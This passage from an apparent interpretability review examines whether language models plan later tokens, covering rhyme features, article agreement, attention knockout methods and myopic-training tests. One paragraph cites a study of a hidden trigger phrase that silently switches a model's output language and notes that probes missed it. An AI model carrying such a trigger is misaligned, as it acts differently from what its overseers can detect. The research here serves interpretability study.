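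One line that the paper presents as a success, "Soft and slow like a timid hare", ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal more than the word. The rate also covers only two words, and injecting a feature shows what it can do, not how often the model relies on such features unaided.

There is little evidence on how often models plan words in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these. Maar and colleagues call the rhyme study qualitative and offer their steering tests as a much simpler alternative.

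### A procedure for telling planning from improvisation

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turns the rabbit example into two conditions that researchers can check on any prompt. The conditions concern a feature at one position, the token the model is about to write, and a later token.

*Future-token encoding* requires the feature's decoder vector to favour the later token, which in practice means that this token is among the ten or so that the vector promotes most.

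*Precursor influence* requires the feature to affect the tokens leading up to the later token. When the experimenter subtracts the feature's direction and lets the model continue, the next token must change, at least one token between that one and the later token must change, and the later token must no longer appear.

Under this test, a feature that meets both conditions counts as planning. A feature that favours the later token but affects it only from the position just before it counts as improvisation. The test is inconclusive if the later token already appears in the prompt or the altered text is nonsense.

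Testing every feature at every layer and position would take more than 40 million trials for a 100-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B. (The paper's own total is ten times too small.) The procedure therefore narrows the search:

1. Find the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's output for the token it is about to write. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position.
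2. Keep those that favour some later token, and group the ones that share a layer, a position and a later token. A group has about 50 members.
3. Subtract each group at several strengths and check for precursor influence.
4. For groups that pass, work backwards to the earliest position where the effect holds.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token to identify improvisation.

For the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features met both conditions. Features for the sound and for compulsion ("had to grab", "must") contributed to "habit", but features that favoured the word itself mattered only at the last step. This agrees with the line-break patching results, since patching failed almost completely in the same model.

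Nainani and colleagues then applied the procedure to 60 short Python problems that the model could solve. It found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and assigned neither label to the other 36. So it found planning in just over half of the problems it labeled, but in only 22% of all 60.

In one quite convincing case of planning, the model writes a program to form the largest number from a list of digits, and begins it with `digits.sort()`. A layer 17 feature that is active just before the model writes "digits" makes "sort" more likely. Without this feature, the program starts with `max_num =`, never sorts the digits and fails its tests.

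In another case, the conditions gave a false positive. For a function that computes tetrahedral numbers, the procedure identified a feature as a plan for the "2" in `(n+2)`, at layer 0 on the word "find", the nineteenth token of the prompt. Only a standard opening comes before that word, so the model hasn't yet read which function to write, and the feature cannot be a plan for this formula. Subtracting it still changed the program, but many disturbances early in a prompt might do the same. A good control would subtract equally strong features that favour unrelated tokens and count how often the later token still disappears.

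The same study compared the instruction-tuned model with its base model. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It also had its own planning features, some of them for wrong tokens, and suppressing one of the wrong-token features restored a correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning without creating it. However, they chose all the problems from those that the tuned model could solve, so the planning problems may also just be harder.

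### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning, terms that Maar and colleagues also use. A single internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). After "The capital of Texas", a feature for "Austin" may cause the model to write "Austin" later, but it doesn't affect the choice of "is", which would come next whatever the capital was. This example therefore shows only forward planning.

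One study built three tasks where a small word has to agree with a later one, and ran them on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Prompt asks for | Later word | Examples | Success on the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | A profession or object | 458 | "an": above 80% only at 14 billion; never at 0.6 and 1.7 billion |
| "is" or "are" | A number of animals | 360 | "is": always at 8 and 14 billion; just below chance at 4 billion |
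| Spanish "el" or "la" | An animal or object | 411 | "la": at most 60% at any size |

The smaller models could often compute the later word but didn't use it to choose the earlier one. They would write "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. On this task, using the answer to choose the verb improves with model size at least as much as the arithmetic does.

After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model writes "an". Its attribution graph contains "accountant" features at "is", which activate features for saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested features like these across the whole dataset. Setting them to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and multiplying them by five greatly helped where a model had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", the usual choice. Boosting randomly chosen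 features didn't help.

The "accountant" features could affect the article directly if their direction overlaps with the direction for "an". To test this, the researchers changed the "accountant" features while preventing all other features from responding. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features. This is better evidence than the effect of a steering vector that may already contain the article.

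Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also predict "is" before "1 dog left", where that explanation is less plausible. The mechanism doesn't extend to every language, though. In the Spanish task, the models had few features for the later noun, and changing them had little effect.

### Where the larger models still fail

Planning the rhyme in a couplet requires looking further ahead, and even the 14-billion-parameter model mostly retrieves the rhyme late. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line break cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen activated these features early, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two words too soon.

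In the larger models, steering towards a new rhyme also changed words earlier in the line. To check whether these words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. Because the changed words didn't make the new rhyme noticeably more likely, Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning without strong backward planning.

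The study did find signs of planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers also boosted features of this kind while the models continued simple stories. Even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

In a separate experiment, Hanna and Ameisen repeated a test by Dong and colleagues in which a probe predicts the animal that a story will introduce. The probes worked well on some models. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the hidden states at the end of the prompt with those from another story, the other story's animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The replaced states therefore seldom determined the choice on their own, although a failed patch doesn't prove that they were irrelevant.

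### Four definitions, one article

Whether the "accountant" feature at "is" counts as planning depends on the definition.

| Definition | Requirement | Does "an accountant" count? |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable information (Pochinkov and colleagues) | A decoder can recover later text from the state | Yes, if it can recover "accountant" at "is" |
| Forward and backward planning (Hanna and Ameisen) | The feature causes the later word and a context that suits it | Yes |
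| Future-token encoding and precursor influence (Nainani and colleagues) | The feature favours the later token; removing it changes the token about to be written, one in between and the later token | Not as written |
| Pre-caching (Wu and colleagues) | The model computes the feature because it lowers later losses | Unknown |

The third answer is a technicality, because "accountant" comes straight after "an" and no token between them could change. Nainani and colleagues say their conditions work at any distance of one token or more, so they probably didn't intend to exclude this case.

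The last row reflects a disagreement about what is worth measuring. Hanna and Ameisen require the later word to shape what comes before it. In this example, computing "accountant" at "is" helps the model choose the very next token, "an". The loss on "an" alone could therefore have trained the model to compute "accountant", so a myopic model could pass the test, just as a myopic chess model could work out later moves to choose the present one. The experiment shows that the model uses information about a later word, but that information is already useful at the position where the model computes it.

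The "rabbit" feature is a better candidate for pre-caching. It is active at the line break, but its clearest effect before the rhyme is on the word "like" in "His hunger was like". Researchers could test whether it is also useful at the line break by computing its ratio $Q$, which compares its effect on "His" with its effect on later words.

### Errors, labels and missing attention

The transcoders reproduce the models imperfectly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% while using 235 features per token on average. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing the feed-forward layers with transcoders preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. Adding error nodes makes the outputs match on a given prompt but doesn't explain what the transcoders miss. The missing part could include the representation of a planned word,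 so failing to find a feature for that word is only weak evidence that the model is improvising.

A substitute model can also produce the same output as the original through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. Changes in what the original model writes are therefore better evidence than the arrows in a graph.

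The feature labels may also be wrong. Hanna and Ameisen's program counted a feature as planning if it promoted the later word or if that word appeared in at least five of the ten examples that activated it most strongly. Such a feature might respond to a broader subject, such as finance, or to only some uses of the word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, although many features seemed to mean "say during". They also mislabelled features for addition, where the correct meaning is much easier to check. Boosting features for other words that take "an", such as "engineer", would show whether the effect requires the planned word or occurs with any noun that starts with a vowel.

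An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. Given "Aunt Sally" earlier in a text and then "Aunt" again, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the first "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out the record that "Aunt" came before the first "Sally". In an induction head, that record is part of the key and lets the head find the position. If a model prepares for later tokens by writing such records, an attribution graph can miss the preparation entirely, even when every feature in the graph is labeled correctly.

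## Attention knockout: is information stored earlier or read again from its source?

An attribution graph takes a model's attention as given, whereas attention knockout changes it. The experimenter stops chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier ones and checks whether a later prediction stays the same.

Attention knockout can distinguish between two ways a model could produce the same text. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright" and the model ends the second with "night". The model may have stored the rhyme at the line break and used it at the end of the second line, or it may have attended to "fright" again at the end of the second line and worked out a rhyme there. Only the first case involves computation at the line break for the later rhyme.

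### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how models recall facts. It has four steps:

1. Choose the positions that read (for example, every word of the second line) and the position they may no longer read ("fright").
2. Choose a window of neighbouring layers.
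3. In every attention head in those layers, set the attention score of each chosen pair to minus infinity before the softmax.
4. Let the model compute everything else as usual, and measure how much the probability of its original prediction falls.

The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero and rescales the other weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose an attention head gives three earlier positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the experimenter blocks the first. The other two weights add up to 0.4, so dividing each by 0.4 gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Blocking the first position therefore also multiplies the weights on the other two by 2.5.

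Other ways of removing a position change the head's output differently. In this example, the three positions hold the values 5, 2 and 4.

| Intervention on the first position | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Attention knockout | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Delete its entry from the cache | 0.75, 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Replace its value with an average, here 3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.8 |

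Deleting a cache entry affects this head just as a knockout does, but no later position can read a deleted entry, whereas a knockout can spare some readers. (Monea and colleagues used a coarse version of deletion when they limited their models' permanent cache to the last 64 tokens.)

Geva and colleagues regard zeroing the values as effectively the same as blocking attention. Zeroing does remove the information, but 60% of the head's attention now brings in nothing, so the output shrinks. Replacing the values with an average is less abrupt, but the average keeps whatever the averaged texts have in common. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), which replaces the outputs of attention heads with averages, warns that this can include information about the task and the format of the prompt.

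For deletion and knockout, a short formula gives the change at one head. If the blocked position has weight $a$ and value $v$, and the full output is $o$, then

$$o_{\text{blocked}}=\frac{o-a\,v}{1-a},\qquad o_{\text{blocked}}-o=\frac{a}{1-a}\,(o-v).$$

In the example, the change is $1.5\times(4-5)=-1.5$. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses the first formula to choose which cache entries to evict. The second formula shows that a position can get most of a head's attention and still make little difference if its value is close to the head's output, so attention weights alone are a poor guide to a position's effect.

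### Which layers to block

If the experimenter blocks attention in only one layer, the same information can cross in the layer above or below. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. When they blocked only one layer at a time, some of their effects in GPT-2 disappeared. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports a similar problem with other interventions. Removing one layer usually had little effect, but removing a block of layers disrupted retrieval.

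The window also has to be at the right depth, which patching can help find. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) traced how the model Phi-2 represents "hot dog" as food in a sentence that continues with "was". At layer 2, replacing the state at "dog" destroyed the food meaning. By layer 20, the same replacement had no effect, because attention had already copied the meaning to "was". A knockout between these two positions at layer 20 would not detect this transfer, which happened in earlier layers.

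A window can also be too wide. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) reports that blocking nine layers did much more damage in the smallest models tested, where nine layers were 37.5% of the stack, than in larger models.

### A fact stored at the end of its subject

A model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For each model, Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 prompts of this kind that it completed correctly. They blocked the last position ("by") from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words within a window of layers, and repeated the test as they moved the window up through the model.

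Blocking attention from the last position to the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, mostly at lower layers. So information about the requested attribute reaches the last position first, followed by information about the subject.

Next, they blocked the last position from reading any of the subject's positions except one. In GPT-2, the prediction usually survived if the remaining position was the subject's final token, and otherwise lost 50% to 100% of its probability. In the example, this means "Beats" contributes to the prediction through "Music", an intermediate position.

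That alone doesn't show that the model uses anything it computed at "Music", because the word itself might be enough. To test this, Geva and colleagues made attention in later layers read the subject's states from an early layer, which kept the words available but removed the later processing. Attention then retrieved the right answer up to 50% less often. So the last position relies on results computed at the subject as well as on the words.

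When Geva and colleagues translated the state at the subject's last token into vocabulary items, close to half of the top 50 were related to the subject, but the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average. The model seems to gather many facts about Beats Music in advance and select the owner once it has processed "is owned by", which combines storing information earlier with computing on demand.

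Endy and colleagues found the same late reading of the subject in Llama 3, Mistral and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state. The components that build the stored information seem to vary more across models. Geva and colleagues traced it mainly to early feed-forward layers, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found a larger contribution from early attention layers in Qwen models.

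### Sentiment collected at punctuation

A comma has no subject matter, so it is a clearer intermediate position than "Music". Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia-2.8B short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. After an invitation to a gala, the story ends with a phrase such as "John feels very", and the model must choose between words such as "excited" and "nervous".

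Tigges and colleagues replaced the attention values at a comma with values from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed because otherwise the model could have attended less to the altered comma.

| Values replaced | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma only | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

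The comma carries about as much of the sentiment as all the words before it combined. Punctuation also mattered more, relative to the phrase before it, when the phrase was further away. In versions with a full stop after the phrase, replacing the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrase when no irrelevant tokens followed, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase. Models may depend more on collected information when its source is far away, but the evidence comes from one model and one story template.

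On real film reviews, removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only from the commas reduced accuracy to 82%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the sentiment effect passes through commas. The share appears smaller, about a quarter, when measured by logit difference, which fell by 71% with the direction removed from every token and by 18% with it removed only from the commas. The two measures disagree because accuracy changes only when a different answer gets the higher logit.

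These experiments change the information stored at a comma, but later tokens can still attend to it. To learn what the model would do without access to the comma, the experimenter has to block that attention.

### Blocking the source, the intermediate position, or both

For the couplet, the source is "fright", the intermediate position is the line break, and the readers are all the positions in the second line. Blocking attention from only the last reader isn't enough, because earlier readers, such as those in "and hoped that", could pick up information about the rhyme and pass it to the last one. The experimenter blocks the readers' attention to "fright" alone, to the line break alone, and then to both.

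| How the model gets the rhyme | Source blocked | Line break blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a record at the line break | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Reads "fright" again | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Can use either | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Needs both | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Uses some other position | Survives | Survives | Survives |

In the earlier result, Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when either position was blocked alone. The model may be able to use either position, or it may use some other one. Only blocking both together distinguishes these possibilities.

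Blocking all attention to the line break also hides any other information stored there, such as the fact that a new line has begun. A more specific test lets later tokens attend to the line break but stops the line break from attending to "fright". The line break may still get the rhyme from the comma before it, so the test should also stop the comma from attending to "fright".

Most results will fall between survival and failure. Let $E_S$, $E_I$ and $E_{SI}$ be the drop in the logit difference after blocking the source, the intermediate position and both. If $E_{SI}$ is clearly larger than $E_S+E_I$, each position partly compensates when only the other is blocked. If it is about equal, they contribute separately. If it is much smaller, the model needs both positions, or their effects overlap. The sentiment results add up exactly (38 + 37 = 75). But that experiment fixed the attention weights,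 so no head could attend more to the phrase when the comma changed, and the experiment couldn't have detected this kind of compensation. A knockout could, because rescaling the weights shifts attention to the remaining positions.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the full comparison, using longer texts. In one example, a text says that Mike Mignola created the comic character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. A later update names a different creator. The models then have to say who employed the creator according to the earlier records.

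The original creator record still has an influence after it is hidden from the question, because the model processed the later text while it could attend to the record. So Zhou and colleagues also recomputed all the later states with the record hidden. The table gives the share of 600 such questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Record hidden from the question | Later states rebuilt without it too |
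|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

Hiding the record lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points, and rebuilding the later states lowered it by another 20 to 41. Much of the information was therefore available in states computed after the record. Deleting the hidden entries from the cache and closing the gap changed accuracy by at most about one point, so deletion and blocking had nearly the same effect here.

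To complete the comparison, an experimenter would rebuild the later states without the record but let the question tokens attend to it. If accuracy stayed high, the models could recover the answer directly from the record as well as from the stored states. The rebuilt states also cover every position after the record, so the result shows that the models stored the information but not where they stored it.

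### Storing where to look

If the intermediate position stores a pointer to the source, the model needs both positions. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found such a case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Each image shows a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. The prompt asks "What is the letter inside the star?" and has a colon some tokens later, right before the answer.

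The model already works out which panel to use at the word "star". Sixteen attention heads at the colon then read that result. When the experimenters blocked these heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% after they blocked sixteen random heads in the same layers. (The block covered all the text, so it doesn't single out "star".)

Patching showed that "star" stores the location of a panel. In a separate run, the experimenters changed the state at "star" to point to another panel. They then had the sixteen heads in an otherwise unedited run read the values at "star" from the separate run. In 89.0% of cases, the model answered with the letter in the new panel of its own image. The model therefore reads the letter from the image only when it has to answer. A probe for the letter at "star" would probably fail, even though the model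 has done part of the computation there.

If several panels contain a star, the model lists their letters and has to keep track of its place. It can't pass a running record from answer to answer indefinitely, because each pass moves the record up at least one layer and the model has a fixed number of layers. Gandikota and colleagues found that the model instead works out its place again at each comma from the letters it has already written. An apparently lasting internal plan can therefore depend on the model reading its own output.

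In an induction head, information stored at an earlier position also determines where a later position attends. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three operations. If "Anna Oslo" appears early in a text and "Anna" appears again, *carrying* writes "Anna" into the state at "Oslo", *matching* finds that position from the second "Anna", and *copying* retrieves "Oslo". When carrying was disrupted in Qwen3.5-4B, restoring only the original key at "Oslo" recovered 98% of the loss, far more than restoring the value or the query.

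A knockout removes both the matching of queries to keys and the copying of values, so it can't separate their effects. Changing only the values leaves the matching intact, but the result can mislead when the keys also carry information. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) studied models' reports on whether an answer came from the prompt or from their own knowledge. Replacing the values with those from another run often reversed these reports, but not when the relevant part of the values was held at its original level. When the keys also came from the other run, 50% of reports in OLMo-3-7B and 34% in Qwen3-8B were still reversed despite the same correction.

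### Relays, backup routes and control edges

When a position is blocked from attending to a token, information from that token can still reach it through other tokens. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of how irrelevant images mislead a model, tests for this by blocking attention from increasingly large sets of positions. One knockout stops only the final position from attending to the irrelevant images, and another stops all the text after the images from attending to them. If the second has a much larger effect, the information probably reaches the final position through the text in between.

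Probes can show where a relay got its information. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) trains probes on a normal run, then applies them without retraining after a knockout. For the couplet, this would show whether a probe can still read the rhyme at the line break after the experimenter blocks the direct link to "fright".

A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the block worked. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. In layers 3 to 7, attention gathers information about the trigger at the last position. Probes classified the state there as English through many of the later layers, yet corrupting that state at any layer stopped the switch to French. The probes clearly missed something, although the corruption test is not decisive,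 because the model makes its prediction from that same position and the corruption also harmed its other abilities.

In hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, information can still pass through the recurrent layers when attention is blocked. When Cheng and colleagues strengthened the recurrent state in small hybrids, the models still recalled well but carried little information into the key. A failed knockout in such a model is weak evidence about whether it stored anything.

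Backup routes can stay hidden even when the experimenter blocks the right edges. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied a model that chooses among answer options, each with a name and a description. The model reads the whole input in both directions and writes no text, so it isn't an example of look-ahead, but it shows the problem. After the experimenters swapped the names, one version of the model followed the misleading name in 66.9% of cases. Blocking its attention to the names in four middle layers reduced this to 16.2%, while blocking its attention to the question, the other options or the text had no effect.

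Versions trained with randomised names rarely followed a misleading name. But when Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the descriptions, these versions followed the misleading name 56% to 58% of the time. They still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. Similarly, in the models where patching the line break hardly ever changed the rhyme, the line break may still carry information about the rhyme that another source normally outweighs.

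Blocking can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the missing information. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, hiding an old record made two Gemma models keep generating until the length limit in 117 of 120 answers, although 103 of those answers began with the complete correct reply. By contrast, when Endy and colleagues blocked the last position's link to itself in the upper layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1.

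The first token of a text needs a separate check because blocking attention to it usually harms the prediction in GPT-2 and GPT-J, whatever the token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest effect of blocking attention to the subject fell from 60% to 40%.

Comparing each knockout with knockouts of control edges can separate such general damage from the loss of particular information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares blocking the edge to the relevant bracket with blocking randomly chosen edges, and Zhou and colleagues hide an equal number of tokens from an irrelevant note. The control edges should match the original edges in distance and attention weight, because blocking a weight of 0.6 shifts far more attention to other positions than blocking a weight of 0.1.

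For "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a reasonable control would block attention from the same positions to "sense" at the same layers. A narrower test could block attention from the line break to the rhyme word in only the five heads that *Where's the Plan?* identified in Gemma-3-27B. The experimenter could then compare the result with blocking the same attention in five other heads where it is about as strong.

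## Why deliberate preparation and incidental reuse are hard to tell apart

A well-controlled knockout could show that a model uses information stored at the line break to choose its rhyme, but the result would be the same whether training put that information there to help with the rhyme or with the next word. Myopic training and influence accounting address this difference more directly, but several confounds can also distort their results, and no single method removes all of them.

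### Features that help now and later

In ordinary text, much of what helps a model predict the next token also helps it predict later ones. Suppose that knowing an article is about whales lowers the loss by 0.02 at each of 60 positions. A "whale" feature computed at the first position then lowers the next-token loss by 0.02 and the later losses by up to 1.18 in total. The training signal from the later losses can be much larger, but the signal from the next-token loss might be enough to form the feature by itself. If it is, pre-caching and breadcrumbs both predict the same feature at the same position.

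If the feature still forms under myopic training, the losses on later tokens weren't necessary for it, though they may have made it form sooner or become stronger in an ordinary model. The same caution applies to the grammatical features that survived myopic training on TinyStories, and to GPT-2's myopia gap of 0.12. Wu and colleagues conclude that models of GPT-2's size "do not intentionally prepare information for the future" to a significant extent. The gap supports the narrower claim that such models could predict almost as well without this preparation.

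A cleaner test needs a feature that helps later predictions and is no use for the next one.

### What counts as useless for the next token

Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal next-token predictor doesn't compute it. This definition can be too broad, because a feature that the real model relies on for its next prediction counts as useless if an optimal predictor can reach the right probabilities without it.

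In natural language the definition is more often too strict, because nearly every fact about the context shifts the next-token probabilities a little. janus gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower", where a model starts to retrieve the tower's location although the next token is almost certainly "is". Suppose that knowing the location raises the probability of "in" from 5.0% to its correct value of 5.5%. That lowers the average next-token loss by about 0.00026. If one text in ten goes on to name the city, and knowing the location triples the probability of "Paris" there, the later loss falls by about 0.11 on average. The location does help predict the next token, but it lowers the later loss by more than 400 times as much.

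Whether myopic training would produce such a feature depends on the model's capacity. A model with spare capacity might learn it for the gain of 0.00026, while a small model would use its capacity for something else. The same feature in the same text could therefore be a breadcrumb in one model and pre-cached in another. It makes more sense to report how useful a feature is for the current token and for later ones than to sort features into useful and useless.

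Othello avoids most of this problem. Rofin and colleagues generated games by picking each move at random from the legal ones, so a square that doesn't affect which moves are legal has no effect on the next-move probabilities. In games between skilled players, such a square could affect the probabilities by changing which legal move is best.

Even in Othello, the test can miss useful discs because it flips only one at a time. If a move is legal along two lines, flipping a disc on either line leaves the move legal, so the test may count both discs as useless. But a predictor needs at least one of them to determine that the move is legal.

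### Continuations that the context already fixes

A probe can predict later tokens even if the model did not prepare for them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The hidden state at "4" only has to encode the number 4, and the probe can learn that 8 comes two tokens later. This problem affects every result that relies on decoding alone, including the rhyme probes.

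A text-only baseline estimates how much a probe can achieve this way. A more direct remedy is to vary the later token while keeping the current and next tokens the same. Suppose some sequences keep counting up by twos and others turn back after 6, and a word at the start indicates which. At "4", the next token is 6 in both cases, but the one after that is either 8 or 4, so the probe can no longer predict it just by recognising "4".

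If the opening word determines the later token, a linear probe could predict that token even if the model had merely copied the opening word to the probed position. The later token should therefore depend on a combination of two earlier words that a linear probe can't work out from separate copies of them.

### A hypothetical case with matched prompts

The following experiment is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. A small transformer trains on texts like these:

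- Ann had tea. Bob had tea. So they chose alike.
- Ann had tea. Bob had milk. So they chose differently.

Each drink is tea or milk at random, and every word and full stop is one token. The token after the second full stop is always "So". Comparing the drinks doesn't help with any prediction up to that point, but the last word, four tokens after the second full stop, depends entirely on the comparison.

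The experimenter runs five tests at the second full stop:

1. *Probe.* A linear probe tries to read whether the drinks match. On an untrained model it scores 55%, because random layers mix the two drinks a little.
2. *Patch.* The experimenter replaces the states there, at every layer, with states from a prompt that has the opposite answer, and counts how often the last word changes.
3. *Knockout.* The words "So they chose" may attend only to the second full stop and to one another.
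4. *Myopic retraining.* A new model trains without the gradient from later losses, and the experimenter fits a new probe.
5. *Myopic retraining with separate weights.* The positions up to the second full stop also get their own weights, which removes circuit sharing with later positions.

The patch needs a control because the state might hold only a copy of Bob's drink, which a later position then compares with Ann's. If both drinks are tea in the original prompt, both are milk in the control donor. A stored answer would be the same in both prompts, so the patch should change nothing. A copied "milk" would not match Ann's tea, so the last word would change to "differently".

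| Test | Pre-caching | Circuit sharing | Breadcrumbs | Rereading the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 96% | 93% | 95% | 56% |
| Answers changed by the patch | 88% | 82% | 86% | 2% |
| Correct answers under the knockout | 94% | 90% | 93% | 50% |
| Probe accuracy after myopic retraining | 57% | 92% | 94% | 55% |
| Probe accuracy after myopic retraining with separate weights | 55% | 56% | 93% | 55% |

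Rereading is easy to recognise. If the model rereads "tea" and "milk" to predict the last word, patching the full stop has almost no effect and the knockout reduces accuracy to chance. The probe could still score well if the model computed the comparison at the full stop but never used it.

The other three explanations predict nearly the same results in the first three tests, because those tests examine a finished model. Only retraining can distinguish them. If the comparison disappears under myopic training, the later losses were needed for the model to learn it at the full stop, which favours pre-caching. If the comparison disappears only when the weights are also separate, the likely cause is circuit sharing. In that case, the weights learned to compare drinks at "chose", where doing so helps predict the next word, and they make the same comparison at the full stop.

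If the comparison still appears after both kinds of retraining, next-token losses up to the full stop were enough to produce it, as in the breadcrumbs explanation. The design is meant to prevent this, so the prompts can't have been properly matched. Perhaps the texts sometimes had "But" instead of "So" when the drinks differed, so comparing the drinks would help predict the next token.

In the pre-caching case, the myopic model might still answer every question correctly by comparing the drinks at "chose". The myopia gap would then be close to zero. Wu and colleagues define the breadcrumbs hypothesis as a small gap, so this task would support it even though losses at later tokens had formed the feature in the ordinary model. The table therefore gives probe accuracy after retraining instead of the loss.

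A low score after myopic retraining could also mean that the myopic model learns slowly. In an exchange included in *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), a summary of the work by Wu and colleagues, a reviewer asked whether training both models for the same number of steps put the myopic one at a disadvantage. One of the original researchers replied that such a disadvantage would strengthen the claim that GPT-2 does little pre-caching, because the true gap between the models would be smaller than the measured one.

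That reply works for a small gap. But slow learning weakens the evidence for pre-caching when that evidence is a large gap or a low score. For the sine task, the researcher added that the myopic model's loss had stayed flat for the whole run, so more training seemed unlikely to help, though they couldn't rule it out.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. In the XOR process that Shai and colleagues studied, some histories have the same next-token distribution but different distributions over later tokens, but they used only probes. Rofin and colleagues used probes and both kinds of retraining on Conditioned Majority, but not patching or knockout. None of the studies described so far applies all five tests to the same matched prompts.

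### A feature can outlive the reason it formed

Even a clear result in the matched-prompt experiment wouldn't show when in training the later losses mattered. A feature may form because it helps with the next token and remain because later predictions have come to depend on it. The reverse is also possible. Rofin and colleagues contrast a "teleological" view, which explains a feature by its role in the finished model, with a developmental view, which explains it by the training signal that produced it. Patching and feature circuits fit the teleological view. The ratio $Q$ is partly developmental, because it describes the training signal, but only near the final weights.

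Training doesn't quickly remove a feature that has stopped being useful. Most runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With the settings Wu and colleagues used for GPT-2, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 3% over the whole run. An obsolete feature could therefore last until other updates overwrote it.

The difference between forming features and keeping them also affects how to compare the two experiments on text. The GPT-2 models started from random weights, so that comparison tests whether a model needs later losses to form its features. The Pythia models started from finished checkpoints, so that comparison is closer to a test of whether a model needs later losses to keep features it already has. The growing gap in Pythia therefore doesn't simply extend the GPT-2 result to larger models.

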